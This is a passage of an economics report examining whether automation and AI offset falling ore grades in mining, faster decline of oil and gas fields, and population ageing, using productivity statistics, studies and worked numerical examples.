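CNEP also counted the working hours needed to move a thousand tonnes of material, a measure that does not depend on how much copper the material contains. The figure rose from 26 to 63 hours at mines of middling productivity, but only from 19 to 22 at the most productive ones. In 2015, the 12 Chilean mines in CNEP's sample averaged 67 hours, compared with 30 at leading mines abroad. After accounting for haul distance, slope and truck size, CNEP concluded that most of the differences between Chilean mines came from how companies managed staff, equipment and mining plans.

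It attributes much of the decline to high copper prices between 2004 and 2014, which led companies to pursue output at the expense of efficiency. TFP fell by about 1 per cent a year even after adjustments for ore grade and construction delays, so the poorer ore was not hiding an overall productivity gain, although some individual technologies may have helped.

Villena and Greve (2018), in *On resource depletion and productivity*, estimate that falling ore grades caused at most 15 per cent of the decline in Chilean copper productivity between 1985 and 2015. A working paper from Chile's central bank, *The Implications of Exhaustible Resource*, gives grades a much larger role. It estimates that they reduced the growth of mining output by 2.96 percentage points a year, while productivity, physical capital and human capital together added 3.75 points. This is strong evidence that other factors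 offset falling grades, but the offset did not necessarily come from technology, because the 3.75 points include machinery that companies bought to handle more rock.

### What driverless trucks and AI save

Mines used automated machines long before the recent advances in AI. In older systems, trucks follow mapped routes using satellite positioning and radar, software assigns them to shovels by fixed rules, and people in distant control rooms operate loaders and drills. Newer systems use neural networks to recognise people and rocks in camera images, learn schedules from simulations and look for early signs of mechanical failure. Companies often call both kinds AI, so the number of autonomous trucks is a poor measure of how far modern AI has spread.

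Penny Langford reports in the trade publication *Skillings* that semi-autonomous underground loaders have worked at more than 50 mines since 2006. The manufacturer Komatsu said in 2024 that more than 750 of its autonomous haul trucks had entered service worldwide.

*Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few peer-reviewed field tests, at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. The researchers ran five driverless 220-ton trucks with an electric shovel and a bulldozer. Their system combines neural networks with a virtual copy of the mine, where they test the software before it controls a real truck.

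| | Human drivers | Driverless system |
|---|---|---|
| Loading time, seconds | 300 | 265 |
| Unloading time, seconds | 180 | 162 |
| Top speed when empty, km/h | 30 | 40 |
| Top speed when loaded, km/h | 30 | 33 |
| Maximum trips per truck per day | 26 | 35 |

The trucks also used over 12 per cent less fuel per tonne. Much of the gain in trips came from avoiding the two hours a day that human crews spend changing shifts, and from stopping beside the shovel without repeated manoeuvring. An older automated system could have achieved some of this gain.

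The result is promising, but it covers one small fleet, and several of the researchers work for Waytous, which develops autonomous mining systems. The study compares maximum trips rather than the average cost per tonne of coal, so it leaves out the cost of sensors, roadside equipment and control-room staff. Chen and colleagues note that open pits are easier to automate than underground mines and that moving the system to a new site takes laborious adjustment.

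A 35 per cent gain in truck trips may raise mine output by less than 35 per cent because, as Langford points out, the shovel, the crusher or the state of the roads may become the limit once trucks move faster. If haulage makes up a quarter of a mine's costs and automation cuts haulage costs by a fifth, total costs fall 5 per cent. In a mine where poorer ore raises costs by 1.4 per cent a year, that saving would offset less than four years of increases.

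Industry figures for single tasks also suggest gains from automation. Langford cites an industry guideline that automated underground production drills raise productivity by 10 to 20 per cent. Rio Tinto has reported that near-collisions are about one-tenth as common at its autonomous truck sites as at sites with drivers. Fewer accidents are valuable in themselves, but they raise TFP only to the extent that they reduce stoppages and other costs.

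The copper producer Freeport describes several newer uses in *America at 250* (2026). Its Bagdad mine in Arizona has a fully autonomous truck fleet. AI monitors trucks in real time and can trigger a response to a maintenance problem. Sensors in shovels and processing plants measure the material so that staff can adjust the treatment. Freeport presents the sensors as a way to reduce the impact of ore grades, which is a direct claim of an offsetting gain. But the statement gives no figures for cost or output, so it is evidence only that the technology is in use.

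Leaching could matter more than faster trucks for poor ore, because it avoids most of the grinding. Miners pile up low-grade ore, trickle acid through the heap and recover copper from the liquid. Topp and colleagues list heap leaching among the older technologies that made such ore profitable. Freeport wants to feed AI data from the plants that recover copper from this liquid, but reports no gain from this so far.

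Simulations produce larger estimates. Malykhanov and Vosloo (2024), in *Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks*, modelled an open pit after a supplier of autonomous trucks asked for an economic assessment. Switching from human-driven to autonomous 100-ton trucks raised the mine's net present value (the value today of its future profits) by 23 per cent. Autonomous 40-ton trucks raised it by 31 per cent, even though the same trucks with human drivers lowered it by 9 per cent. These are changes in profit, which can be much larger than changes in productivity. If a mine earns $100 for every $80 it spends, cutting its costs by 5 per cent raises its profit by 20 per cent.

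### Five years of falling productivity

None of this is visible in the official Australian statistics. Mining's TFP fell 3.3 per cent in 2024–25, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Industry Multifactor Productivity* (2026). This was the largest fall among the 16 market industries and mining's fifth annual fall in a row. The Productivity Commission's *Annual productivity bulletin 2026* (2026) gives 3.2 per cent, apparently because the bureau publishes logarithmic changes and the commission converts them to ordinary percentages.

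Output fell 1.1 per cent while capital grew 1.5 per cent and hours worked grew 5.6 per cent. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Industry Level KLEMS Multifactor Productivity* (2025) puts the previous year's cost shares at about 87 per cent for capital and 13 per cent for labour. With those shares as weights, lower output accounts for 1.1 percentage points of the fall in multifactor productivity, extra capital for about 1.3 and extra hours for about 0.8.

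The bureau's explanations fit all three parts. Bad weather and maintenance reduced the output of coal, iron ore and gas. Companies took on extra labour to restore production, and the capital stock grew because of heavy construction in earlier years. None of this implies that mining methods got worse.

Weather can have large effects in a single year. In 2005–06, when cyclones flooded iron ore pits in Western Australia and the North West Shelf lost 13 per cent of its annual oil and gas production, the industry's TFP fell 8.8 per cent. Good and bad years tend to cancel out over longer periods, as Topp and colleagues note, so weather is a less convincing explanation for five falls in a row, though it would be more convincing if severe weather had become more common. Cyclones disrupted mining again in early 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian economy grew 0.3% in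 the March quarter* (2026).

Depletion probably contributed as well. In 2023–24, TFP fell 1.2 per cent on a measure that also counts energy, materials and services as inputs. The bureau named the depletion of older mines as one reason for slower output growth that year but did not quantify the effect. Without a yield index for the 2020s, nobody can divide the five-year decline among weather, depletion, prices and construction the way Topp and colleagues divided the earlier one.

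The bureau's cost shares help explain why automation is hard to see. Non-IT capital makes up 55.6 per cent of mining's costs and the industry's own labour only 8.6 per cent. If, over ten years, automation cut the labour needed for a given output by a fifth and the capital needed by 5 per cent, the labour saving would reduce costs by 1.7 per cent and the capital saving by 2.8 per cent. Together they would add about 0.45 points a year to TFP growth. An effect of that size would not be visible in a series that regularly moves by several points. The industry also buys many services from contractors, so savings on contractors' staff could add to the effect.

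Falling TFP in a heavily automated industry therefore doesn't show that automation failed, or that it prevented a steeper fall. Judging by the mine-level tests, these systems probably produce modest savings where companies have installed them. Most of those savings so far probably come from older sensors, maps and dispatch software, since the evidence for newer AI comes largely from short trials and company descriptions.

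### When a lower grade is a choice

Every depletion adjustment treats the fall in grades as something that happened to the industry, yet companies decide which rock to process. They set a cut-off grade, below which rock is not worth treating:

*cut-off grade = cost of treating a tonne of ore ÷ (metal price × share of metal recovered)*

If treating a tonne of ore costs $20, copper sells for $8,000 a tonne and the plant recovers 90 per cent of the metal, the cut-off grade is 0.28 per cent. A price rise to $10,000 lowers the cut-off to 0.22 per cent. So does a new technology that cuts the treatment cost to $16.

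Suppose this mine treats a million tonnes of 0.6 per cent ore a year and has another million tonnes of 0.25 per cent ore on hand. Before the new technology, it leaves the poorer ore alone because each tonne would cost $20 to treat and bring in $18, but afterwards it treats both.

| | Before | After, rich ore only | After, both ores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.425% |
| Copper produced, tonnes | 5,400 | 5,400 | 7,650 |
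| Total cost, $ million | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| Cost per tonne of copper, $ | 3,704 | 2,963 | 4,183 |
| Profit, $ million | 23.2 | 27.2 | 29.2 |

The technology lets the mine treat 25 per cent more ore per unit of input, but copper output per unit of input falls by 11 per cent because the ore is now of a lower grade. Adjusting for the lower grade recovers exactly the 25 per cent gain, so the adjustment measures the technology's effect correctly.

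Without AI, the mine would have kept digging 0.6 per cent ore at the old cost, so there would have been no 11 per cent fall in productivity for the technology to offset. The technology's benefit is cheaper treatment and 2,250 extra tonnes of copper. It also caused the lower average grade. If many mines did the same, the extra supply would push down the copper price and raise the cut-off again.

Cheaper haulage is especially likely to have this effect because it saves more per tonne of copper when the ore grade is lower. In the earlier example, saving 50 cents on each tonne of rock moved is worth $167 per tonne of copper at a grade of 1.0 per cent and $333 at 0.5 per cent.

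In the 1980s, carbon-in-pulp processing let Australian gold miners work low-grade deposits that earlier miners had left behind. High prices have had a similar effect. Topp and colleagues list coal, iron ore and nickel mines that reopened during the boom of the 2000s, many of which closed again after prices fell in 2008. Market analysts at the time described the lower grades at gold mines as a deliberate response to high prices.

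But the timing suggests that choice was not the main cause of Australia's decline. Most mineral prices began rising sharply around 2003–04. Falling yields had already taken 16.8 points off mining TFP between 2000–01 and 2003–04, and their effect weakened in the last two years of the study even though prices remained high. Oil prices rose earlier, but Topp and colleagues found little sign that producers had sped up extraction or kept many old fields open in response.

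Grades can also rise, and improving copper grades raised productivity in Australia during the 1980s and early 1990s. Luengo's thesis on copper mines that supplied over 85 per cent of world output between 1992 and 2010 treats a mine's grade as partly a result of the operator's decisions. The grade falls as the mine uses up its reserves, and it can rise again after a large investment. A falling average grade is therefore poor evidence that the world is running short of a metal. Tilton (2019), in *Our mental models of mineral depletion*, contrasts two ways of thinking about scarcity, one of which starts from the physical stock of a mineral and how fast society uses it up. A technology that makes poorer rock profitable increases the usable stock while lowering the average grade mined.

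To find out how much of the decline in ore grades is a choice, researchers would need to know the grade each mine could have dug as well as the grade it did dig. They could then compare mines that automated at different dates. If, after automating, mines started treating poorer rock than similar mines with human drivers, automation caused part of the decline. If they treated rock of the same grade as those mines at lower cost while their deposits deteriorated, the saving was an offsetting gain.

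## Technology and field decline in oil and gas

Oil companies spend most of their investment budgets on keeping production steady, because a field's output tends to fall every year after its peak. Although this decline is enormous, most of it resembles the ordinary wear of machinery, which every industry has to offset. Conditions worsen only when the lost output becomes more expensive to replace.

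### How fast fields decline

Oil flows into a well because water or expanding gas in the rock pushes it there. Extraction lowers the pressure, and the wells bring up more and more water with the oil. Operators can slow the decline in output by drilling extra wells between the existing ones or by injecting water or gas. The Weyburn field in Saskatchewan peaked in 1966. Injecting carbon dioxide helped raise its output from 18,000 barrels a day in 2000 to 30,000 in 2006, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025).

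The IEA examined the production records of about 15,000 fields. Its observed decline rate is the average yearly fall in a field's output since the peak, including the effect of any investment made to slow it. The natural decline rate is the yearly fall there would be if all investment stopped but day-to-day operating spending continued. Hardly any field declines this way, so the IEA estimates how much output the continuing investment added and subtracts it from actual output.

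| Conventional oil fields past their peak | Observed decline, % a year |
|---|---|
| All fields | 5.6 |
| Largest ("supergiant") fields | 2.7 |
| Small fields | 11.6 |
| Onshore | 4.2 |
| Deep offshore | 10.3 |
| Middle East | 1.8 |
| Europe | 9.7 |

The natural decline rate for the same fields is about 8.5 per cent. If investment stopped everywhere, world oil output, including shale and fields that are still growing, would fall by about 8 per cent a year, from nearly 100 million barrels a day to 42 million in 2035.

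The gap of about three percentage points between the observed and natural decline rates measures the effect of continued investment. It doesn't isolate the effect of better technology, because an extra well drilled with 1980s methods also slows a field's decline.

### Replacement and worsening

Companies have invested about $550 billion a year in oil and gas production since 2019. The IEA estimates that nearly 90 per cent of this, about $500 billion a year, went to replacing lost output. Fatih Birol, the agency's director, said in the press release *Declines in output from existing oil and gas fields have gathered speed* that the industry "has to run much faster just to stand still".

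Replacement spending has three parts:

*replacement spending = output × natural decline rate × cost of adding one barrel a day of new output*

Suppose a country produces a million barrels a day, loses 8 per cent of that each year, and pays $30,000 for each barrel a day of new output. Replacing the lost output costs it $2.4 billion a year. If none of these numbers changes, it will spend the same amount next year, and conditions will not have worsened. A taxi company that replaces an eighth of its cars every year is in the same position. In growth accounting, this steady loss is depreciation. New wells replace old ones, capital and output stay constant, and TFP growth is zero.

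*Mineral depletion, with special reference to petroleum* makes the same distinction. It argues that the economic problem is the cost of continually adding new reserves, not how to divide a fixed stock between present and future. It also reports that the cost of developing reserves had been stable in many countries for long periods.

The IEA also calculates that replacing lost output would have cost about $360 billion a year, rather than $500 billion, if decline rates had stayed at their 1980s levels. The extra $140 billion is a little over $2 for each barrel of oil, or its equivalent in gas, produced worldwide. To offset it, technology would have had to cut replacement costs by 28 per cent.

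That is a better guide to worsening conditions than the 90 per cent share, but it is probably too high, because decline is steeper partly as a result of what companies choose to drill. Between 2010 and 2025, the oil output that the world would lose each year without investment rose from about 4 million to 5.5 million barrels a day. The IEA attributes about 650,000 barrels of the increase to growth in unconventional sources, mainly shale, and another 650,000 to higher total production. Changes in conventional supply, such as more deepwater fields, account for only about 200,000. The agency adds that companies now manage fields to maximise early production, which can make the later decline steeper.

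A fast decline also doesn't have to be expensive. Suppose two wells each cost $10 million and yield 500,000 barrels, one over twenty years and the other over three. Both cost $20 a barrel, and the faster well is the better investment because the money comes back sooner. In the long run, a company that wants steady output will spend the same amount each year whichever type it drills, because every well yields the same number of barrels. But switching to the faster type would greatly increase the company's decline rate.

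The cost of finding and developing a barrel is therefore more informative. In real terms, the cost of finding conventional oil and gas rose by around 50 per cent between 2015 and 2024, as exploration spending fell by about half and discoveries by about 65 per cent. The average discovery has shrunk from about 150 million barrels of oil equivalent in the 1970s to about 40 million since 2010. A company that cuts its exploration budget would normally drop the least promising prospects, which should make each barrel cheaper to find. The rise in costs suggests that the remaining prospects are worse, although one or two very large finds can change the figures considerably.

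Argus Media's *Higher spending needed to maintain oil, gas output* (2025) reports that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, responded to the study by complaining that the IEA's own forecasts of peak oil demand had discouraged investment. If OPEC is right, lower investment would help explain why companies found less oil, but not why each barrel cost more to find.

The cost of developing the fields, by contrast, has fallen by more than a third since 2017 for conventional oil and gas, and by almost half for oil alone, to about $14 a barrel. Exploration makes up only about a tenth of investment, so the saving on development matters much more than the rise in finding costs. The IEA believes the long-run fall comes mostly from better designs and a preference for quick projects and good reservoirs, with cheaper rigs and materials explaining little of it. Part of the saving therefore comes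 from choosing better reservoirs.

### Separating technology from depletion

Steady depletion and steady technical progress are as hard to tell apart statistically in oil and gas as in mining. Cuddington and Moss (1998), in *Technological Change, Depletion and the U.S. Petroleum Industry*, tried to solve this by counting technologies. From trade journals and an earlier industry study, they dated the year in which each of 205 new exploration and development methods came into widespread use between 1947 and 1990. They then estimated an equation for the cost of finding US oil and gas from 1967 to 1990, which in simplified form is

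*ln(cost per unit found) = a − bN + c ln(past discoveries) + d ln(this year's discoveries)*

where *N* is the number of methods in use. The coefficient *b* measures technical progress and *c* measures depletion. New methods arrived in bursts, with twelve in 1972 and only one in 1980, which helps to distinguish them from the steadier growth of past discoveries.

Cuddington and Moss used the equation to simulate costs with no new technology after 1973, assuming companies found as much oil and gas as they actually did.

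| Growth in real finding cost, % a year | Actual | Simulated, with new technology | Simulated, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas, 1970–89 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 22.1 |
| Crude oil, 1969–88 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

The gas result is too large to take literally. If finding costs had risen 22.1 per cent a year, they would have increased about 44-fold in 19 years, and companies would have stopped looking for gas long before that. Cuddington and Moss acknowledge that discoveries might have been very different without new technology. Another version of their model, which let discoveries respond, also gave technology a larger effect on gas than on oil.

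For oil, the effect of technology was not statistically significant. The effect for gas was no longer significant when Cuddington and Moss changed the equation to assume that each additional method matters less than the one before. They also point out a weakness in the count, which gives three-dimensional seismic imaging the same weight as a minor improvement.

Fagan (1997), in *Resource Depletion and Technical Change*, found a stronger effect for oil, using data on 27 large US producers from 1977 to 1994. Depletion raised finding costs by 7 per cent a year onshore and 12 per cent offshore, while by 1994 technical change was reducing them by 15 and 18 per cent a year. Her model accounts for the fact that companies tend to focus on their best prospects when money is short, which could otherwise be mistaken for better technology. Bohi (1998), in *Changing Productivity in U.S. Petroleum Exploration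 and Development*, likewise describes dramatic reductions in finding and development costs over the preceding decade.

The most detailed evidence comes from the Gulf of Mexico. *Technological change and depletion in offshore oil and gas* (Managi, Opaluch and colleagues, 2004) studied 933 fields there between 1947 and 1998, comparing fields of different generations at the same age. For example, it could compare a field that opened in 1970 with one that opened in 1980, each after ten years of operation. This removes the ordinary decline of an ageing field and leaves the changes in technology and in the quality of new fields.

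For each generation, the researchers identified the fields that produced the most oil and gas from given numbers of wells and platforms. They then measured how this best practice changed and how far other fields lagged behind it. They ran the calculation with and without adjustments for field size, water depth, rock porosity and past extraction in the Gulf, and used the difference between the results as their estimate of depletion.

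Before the adjustments, TFP fell by about 17 per cent between 1947 and 1970, changed little until 1982, and then rose by more than 33 per cent. Over the whole period it grew by only about 0.2 per cent a year, because the move to smaller fields and deeper water offset most of a much larger gain from technical progress. The Gulf is therefore a good example of an offsetting gain, with depletion measured separately from productivity.

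Deeper water had disadvantages, but it also gave companies access to larger fields. By the end of the period, water depth was holding productivity back more than field size was.

Managi and colleagues also found that learning by doing and the spread of existing methods each contributed about twice as much to productivity as identifiable inventions did. "Learning by doing" is their label for technical progress that the listed inventions do not explain, so it may include other influences. But if the estimates are roughly right, a new tool may take many years to have its full effect, as more companies adopt it and crews learn to use it.

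Depletion can also outweigh technology. In *Technological change and petroleum exploration in the Gulf of Mexico* (2005), the same team found that depletion dominated exploration in the Gulf for the first two decades, although technology offset it over the full fifty years. *The tug-of-war between resource depletion and technological change*, which covers oil finding costs in eight regions worldwide from 1981 to 2009, reports the reverse order. Technology more than offset depletion almost everywhere until about the mid-1990s, but depletion outweighed it over the last decade of that period. The paper measures technology by cumulative spending on research and development, including spending on projects that failed.

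*Exploration and Development of U.S. Oil and Gas Fields, 1955–2002* attributes the long-run pattern of US drilling mainly to scarcity rather than technical change. That finding is about how many wells companies drilled, so it doesn't directly contradict the studies of costs. The research gives good reason to think that technology has offset depletion for long periods, but it doesn't justify assuming that it always will.

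### Shale

Shale is so dense that oil and gas hardly move through it, so companies drill sideways along the layer and then pump in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock, a process called hydraulic fracturing. A typical shale well produces about 80 per cent of its total output in its first two years. The IEA estimates that more than three quarters of the 10,000 shale oil wells that began producing in the United States in 2025 only made up for declines at older ones.

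Even so, technology improved so much faster than the resource deteriorated that the gain is obvious in the production figures. World shale oil output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2015 to 10 million in 2024, more than 90 per cent of it from the United States. Shale gas output rose from around 150 billion cubic metres in 2010 to 940 billion in 2024. Before oil prices crashed in 2014, US shale producers needed over $90 a barrel to earn a reasonable return on a new well, but by 2024 they needed only about $50.

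The fall in costs probably still understates technical progress. Companies have used up part of their best land, and as the main oil-producing areas mature, new wells yield more gas and less oil. Wells drilled close together can also reduce each other's output. If the rock had stayed as good, costs would presumably have fallen further.

Technology also raised the world's average decline rate, much as it can lower the average ore grade in mining. Without horizontal drilling and fracturing, there would be little fast-declining shale output, so that part of the rise is not a worsening of conditions that technology had to offset.

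Shale costs fell for several reasons. Companies concentrated on their most productive areas, drilled longer wells and drilled several from the same site. Mergers in 2024 gave them adjoining land for still longer wells. A rig now drills about three times as much horizontal length in a day as in 2010, and a well takes 40 per cent less time. It also helped that prices for drilling services fell by more than a third between 2014 and 2016, though they later rose again.

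### What AI adds

Computers have been improving oil exploration since the 1960s. Of the 205 methods that Cuddington and Moss list, about thirty use computers, including digital processing of seismic data in 1965 and three-dimensional seismic imaging in 1981. Crews make seismic images by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes. Neural networks can trace faults and rock layers in these images, a job that geologists used to do by hand. During drilling, software can use sensor readings to steer the bit and adjust its speed and pressure. Similar systems can control pumps and injection wells, or monitor machines for signs that they are about to fail.

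In 2025 the IEA described companies as "seeking ways to deploy" AI for understanding reservoirs, adjusting drilling and production, and predicting maintenance, but it does not estimate how much these uses save. It attributes the past decade's lower development costs to standard designs, better seismic surveys, steerable drills and platforms that normally run without a crew. Some of these technologies may contain AI, but most are older than the recent advances in AI. AI therefore probably accounts for little of the cost reduction up to 2024, though its use may have grown since.

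The usual drilling statistics are poor evidence of AI's effect. Wells per rig rises when drilling gets faster but falls when companies switch to longer wells. Length drilled per day can rise with longer wells even if the bit cuts no faster, because the rig spends less of its time moving and setting up. Output per foot depends heavily on the rock. Cost per barrel reflects all of these influences, as well as the prices of rigs and steel.

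A hypothetical shale company shows how easily AI could get credit for the effects of other changes. Each well costs $4 million plus $400 per horizontal foot, and each of those feet yields 50 barrels over the well's life. The company makes three changes in turn.

| Change | Cost per well, $ million | Barrels per well | Cost per barrel, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000-foot well | 8.0 | 500,000 | 16.00 |
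| Lengthen to 15,000 feet | 10.0 | 750,000 | 13.33 |
| Move to rock that yields 10% more per foot | 10.0 | 825,000 | 12.12 |
| Use AI to cut the cost per foot by 5% | 9.7 | 825,000 | 11.76 |

The cost per barrel falls by 27 per cent, but AI contributes only 36 cents of the $4.24 saving. If automated steering allowed the company to drill the longer wells, part of the saving from those wells would also be due to AI. To find out, the company would have to compare wells of similar length in similar rock, some drilled with the system and some without. A before-and-after comparison of costs wouldn't be enough.

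In older fields, a useful AI system might never produce visible growth. Suppose better control of pumps and injection slowed the decline of conventional fields from 5.6 to 5.1 per cent a year. After ten years, the fields would produce about 5 per cent more than without the system, but their output would still have fallen by 41 per cent. Comparing fields of the same age, as Managi and colleagues did, could reveal the difference, provided that companies had not favoured their best fields when installing the system.

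New conventional projects have recently taken almost twenty years to go from the award of an exploration licence to first oil, so a field that AI helps to find under a licence issued today would probably not start producing until the 2040s. A shale company can start production as little as three months after a well is approved. If AI is making drilling much cheaper, the effect should appear in shale costs long before it appears in world oil output.

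## Ageing populations and labour-replacing machines

An ageing population most obviously reduces the hours a country works per head, whereas poorer ore and declining oil fields make each hour of work less productive. Statisticians record hours separately from output, so when machines make up for the missing workers, the gain can appear in output per hour even if GDP per head is flat. The gain is harder to see if ageing also makes each hour less productive, or if the gain occurs in a service such as nursing, whose output is difficult to measure.

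### Hours per head and output per hour

GDP per head is the product of three numbers:

*GDP per head = output per hour × hours per worker × share of people who work*

For small changes, the growth rates of the three add up to the growth rate of GDP per head. In the hypothetical country below, many people retire over ten years while better machines raise output per hour.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Growth, % a year |
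|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | $50.00 | $55.56 | +1.06 |
| Hours per worker | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Share of people who work | 50% | 45% | −1.05 |
| GDP per head | $40,000 | $40,000 | 0 |

Without the better machines, GDP per head would have fallen to $36,000. Instead it was flat for ten years, so it doesn't show the gain from the machines, but output per hour shows all of it. In the hypothetical mining sector with worsening ore, both measures would have been flat.

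### What ageing costs in the United States

Ageing affects the number of hours worked, and the best American evidence suggests that it also lowers output per hour. If so, labour productivity is not a good guide to what AI contributes in an ageing country.

*The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth, the Labor Force, and Productivity* (Maestas, Mullen and Powell, 2023) relates each US state's growth in GDP per head from 1980 to 2010 to the growth in its share of adults aged 60 or over. Young workers tend to leave a state in decline, so a simple comparison would make its older population look like the cause of the decline. To avoid this, the estimate uses only the ageing that could be predicted from residents' ages ten years earlier and national survival rates. For example, a state with many people in their fifties in 1980 could expect many in their sixties in 1990 whatever happened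 to its economy.

| Effect of a 10 per cent rise in the share aged 60 or over | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | −3.4 |
| Hours per worker | −0.3 |
| Share of people who work | −1.7 |
| GDP per head | −5.5 |

A 10 per cent rise here means, for example, a rise from 24 to 26.4 per cent of adults. Lower output per hour accounts for almost two thirds of the loss of GDP per head. The results were similar when the predictions used the population's age structure from 20, 30 or 40 years earlier. States that aged faster in the following decade also did not grow more slowly in the current one, as they might have if weak economies had simply been ageing faster all along. But the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a loss of roughly 2 to 9 per cent for GDP per head and 0.5 to 6 per cent for output per hour.

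Wages grew less in younger groups too, so older workers being slower is not enough to explain the result. A 10 per cent rise in the older share reduced wages by 3.4 per cent among workers aged 60 and over and by 2.9 per cent among those aged 40 to 59. Maestas and colleagues suggest that younger workers may lose the help of experienced colleagues who retire, or that fewer businesses start in ageing places, but they could not test these explanations directly.

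If lost experience is part of the problem, AI might offset some of it. Sytsma describes a study of customer service in which an AI assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent among novices and less skilled workers. The assistant in effect passed on the habits of the best performers. But the study was not about retirement, and some of what a senior engineer or nurse knows is probably harder to pass on.

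Between 1980 and 2010, the older share of the US population rose by 16.8 per cent. Maestas and colleagues estimate that this reduced growth in GDP per head by 0.3 percentage points a year, when growth averaged 1.88 per cent. They extrapolate a loss of 1.2 points a year for 2010–2020, when the older share rose 21 per cent, and 0.6 points a year for 2020–2030. The estimates come from comparing states, so they leave out anything that affects the whole country equally, such as a higher payroll tax to pay for pensions, which would add to the loss, or a later retirement age, which would reduce it.

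Taken at face value, the estimate for the 2020s implies that ageing reduces growth in output per hour by about 0.4 percentage points a year. AI would have to add that much to labour productivity growth to offset this effect, and 0.6 points to offset the effect of ageing on growth in GDP per head. Sytsma cites a range of 0.1 to 1.5 points a year for AI's contribution to productivity growth through 2040. At the lower end, ageing would hide AI's contribution, while at the upper end the gain would be obvious.

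Many long-term forecasts leave out the effect of ageing on productivity. Maestas and colleagues cite a 2012 projection by the US National Research Council, which expected ageing to slow economic growth by 0.33 to 0.55 percentage points a year, entirely through a slower-growing labour force. A forecaster who assumes this will underestimate the contribution of new technology, because any productivity lost to ageing will look like slow technical progress.

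### AI in official and business forecasts

Forecasters now commonly weigh AI's contribution to growth against the drag from ageing. Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide* reports that the Conference Board, a business research group, expects US GDP to grow by 1.9 per cent a year between 2025 and 2039, down from 2.4 per cent since 2000. The group attributes the slowdown to ageing, stricter immigration policy and fiscal pressure, and expects that by 2030 there will barely be enough new workers to replace those who retire. The Conference Board's *Global Economic Outlook 2026* includes AI and automation among the advances that "partially offset" the demographic drag and higher interest rates.

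The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, has a similar outlook. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), CBO projects that real GDP will grow 2.2 per cent in 2026 and then 1.8 per cent a year until 2036. It attributes the later figure to "offsetting factors" that include faster productivity growth from generative AI and slow growth of the labour supply due to ageing.

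These are forecasts of total GDP, so part of the expected slowdown reflects slower population growth. If a country's population growth and GDP growth both fall by half a point, GDP per head grows as fast as before. Population growth also depends on immigration policy. According to Fortune (2026), CBO expects reduced net immigration to leave the United States with 5.3 million fewer people in a decade. The half-point slowdown in the Conference Board's forecast therefore doesn't measure how much ageing reduces GDP per head.

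The forecasts also do not show that AI is offsetting anything yet, because the forecasters built in the assumption that AI will raise productivity. If growth turns out to be 1.8 per cent, AI may have contributed the assumed amount, or it may have contributed less while immigration was higher than expected.

### Robots as a response to ageing

In mining, better technology can lower ore grades by making poor rock worth digging. With ageing, the worsening conditions can instead prompt the use of technology, because a shortage of workers leads firms to buy machines.

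Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, assume that a firm uses a machine for a task only when the machine is cheaper than a worker. Suppose a factory pays welders $30 an hour and a robot could do the same work for $35, so the factory keeps its welders. Then many welders retire and the wage rises to $40, so the factory buys the robot. Its costs rise by $5 an hour instead of $10. The robot offsets half of the increase caused by ageing, but the factory would not have bought it without ageing.

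They tested the idea with data on industrial robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. The measure includes a forecast because robots last about 12 years, so firms buying them have to consider their future workforce. A rise of 10 percentage points in this ratio went with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers. The average increase over the period was about 3 per thousand. Ageing explained about 35 per cent of the differences in robot adoption between countries. If the United States had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between them would have been half as large.

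Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results when they used only the ageing predicted by birth rates from 1950 to 1985, so the relation probably isn't due to migrants moving to or from automated economies. They also found more robot-installation firms in American local labour markets that aged faster because of past birth rates. Countries that aged quickly also developed and exported more automation technology, so some of the robots in younger countries may exist because Germany and South Korea were ageing.

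The offset identity still holds when one term affects another, but the terms must be defined carefully. Suppose ageing directly lowers annual growth by 1 percentage point and leads firms to install robots that add 0.4 points. Other robots, which firms would have bought anyway, add 0.5 points. Together, ageing and robots lower growth by 0.1 points.

| Comparison | Effect on growth, points a year |
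|---|---|
| Same ageing, with and without any robots | +0.9 |
| With and without ageing, letting firms adjust their robot purchases | −0.6 |
| Sum of the two | +0.3 |

Both comparisons are correct, but adding them counts the 0.4 points from ageing-induced robots twice. Like the −0.6, the estimate by Maestas and colleagues already includes whatever automation a state adopted because it was ageing, so adding the full contribution of robots to it would overstate the outlook for growth.

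Ageing probably does not encourage the use of AI in offices in the same way. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots mostly replace people in manual production jobs, which workers tend to leave after about 50. Older people are more likely to have office and service jobs, and in the researchers' model ageing makes that kind of labour relatively plentiful and cheap. They found no effect of ageing on the adoption of computers. AI that does office work may therefore be less of a response to ageing than industrial robots were, though a general shortage of workers could still encourage firms to use it.

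### The case that ageing need not slow growth

Some economists doubt that ageing must lower growth per head. A shortage of labour raises wages, so firms invest in more equipment per worker and in better technology, which may make up for the lost labour. Maestas and colleagues cite 1990 work by Cutler and others that found ageing went with faster growth of output per head in rich countries between 1960 and 1985. They also cite a 2017 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo that found a positive relation between an ageing workforce and growth per head across 169 countries from 1990 to 2015.

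A 2019 reply by Eggertsson and colleagues showed that the relation turns negative where ageing does not lead to more capital per worker. This happened in the United States and other rich countries between 2008 and 2015, because interest rates were already so low that they could not fall far enough to turn extra saving into investment.

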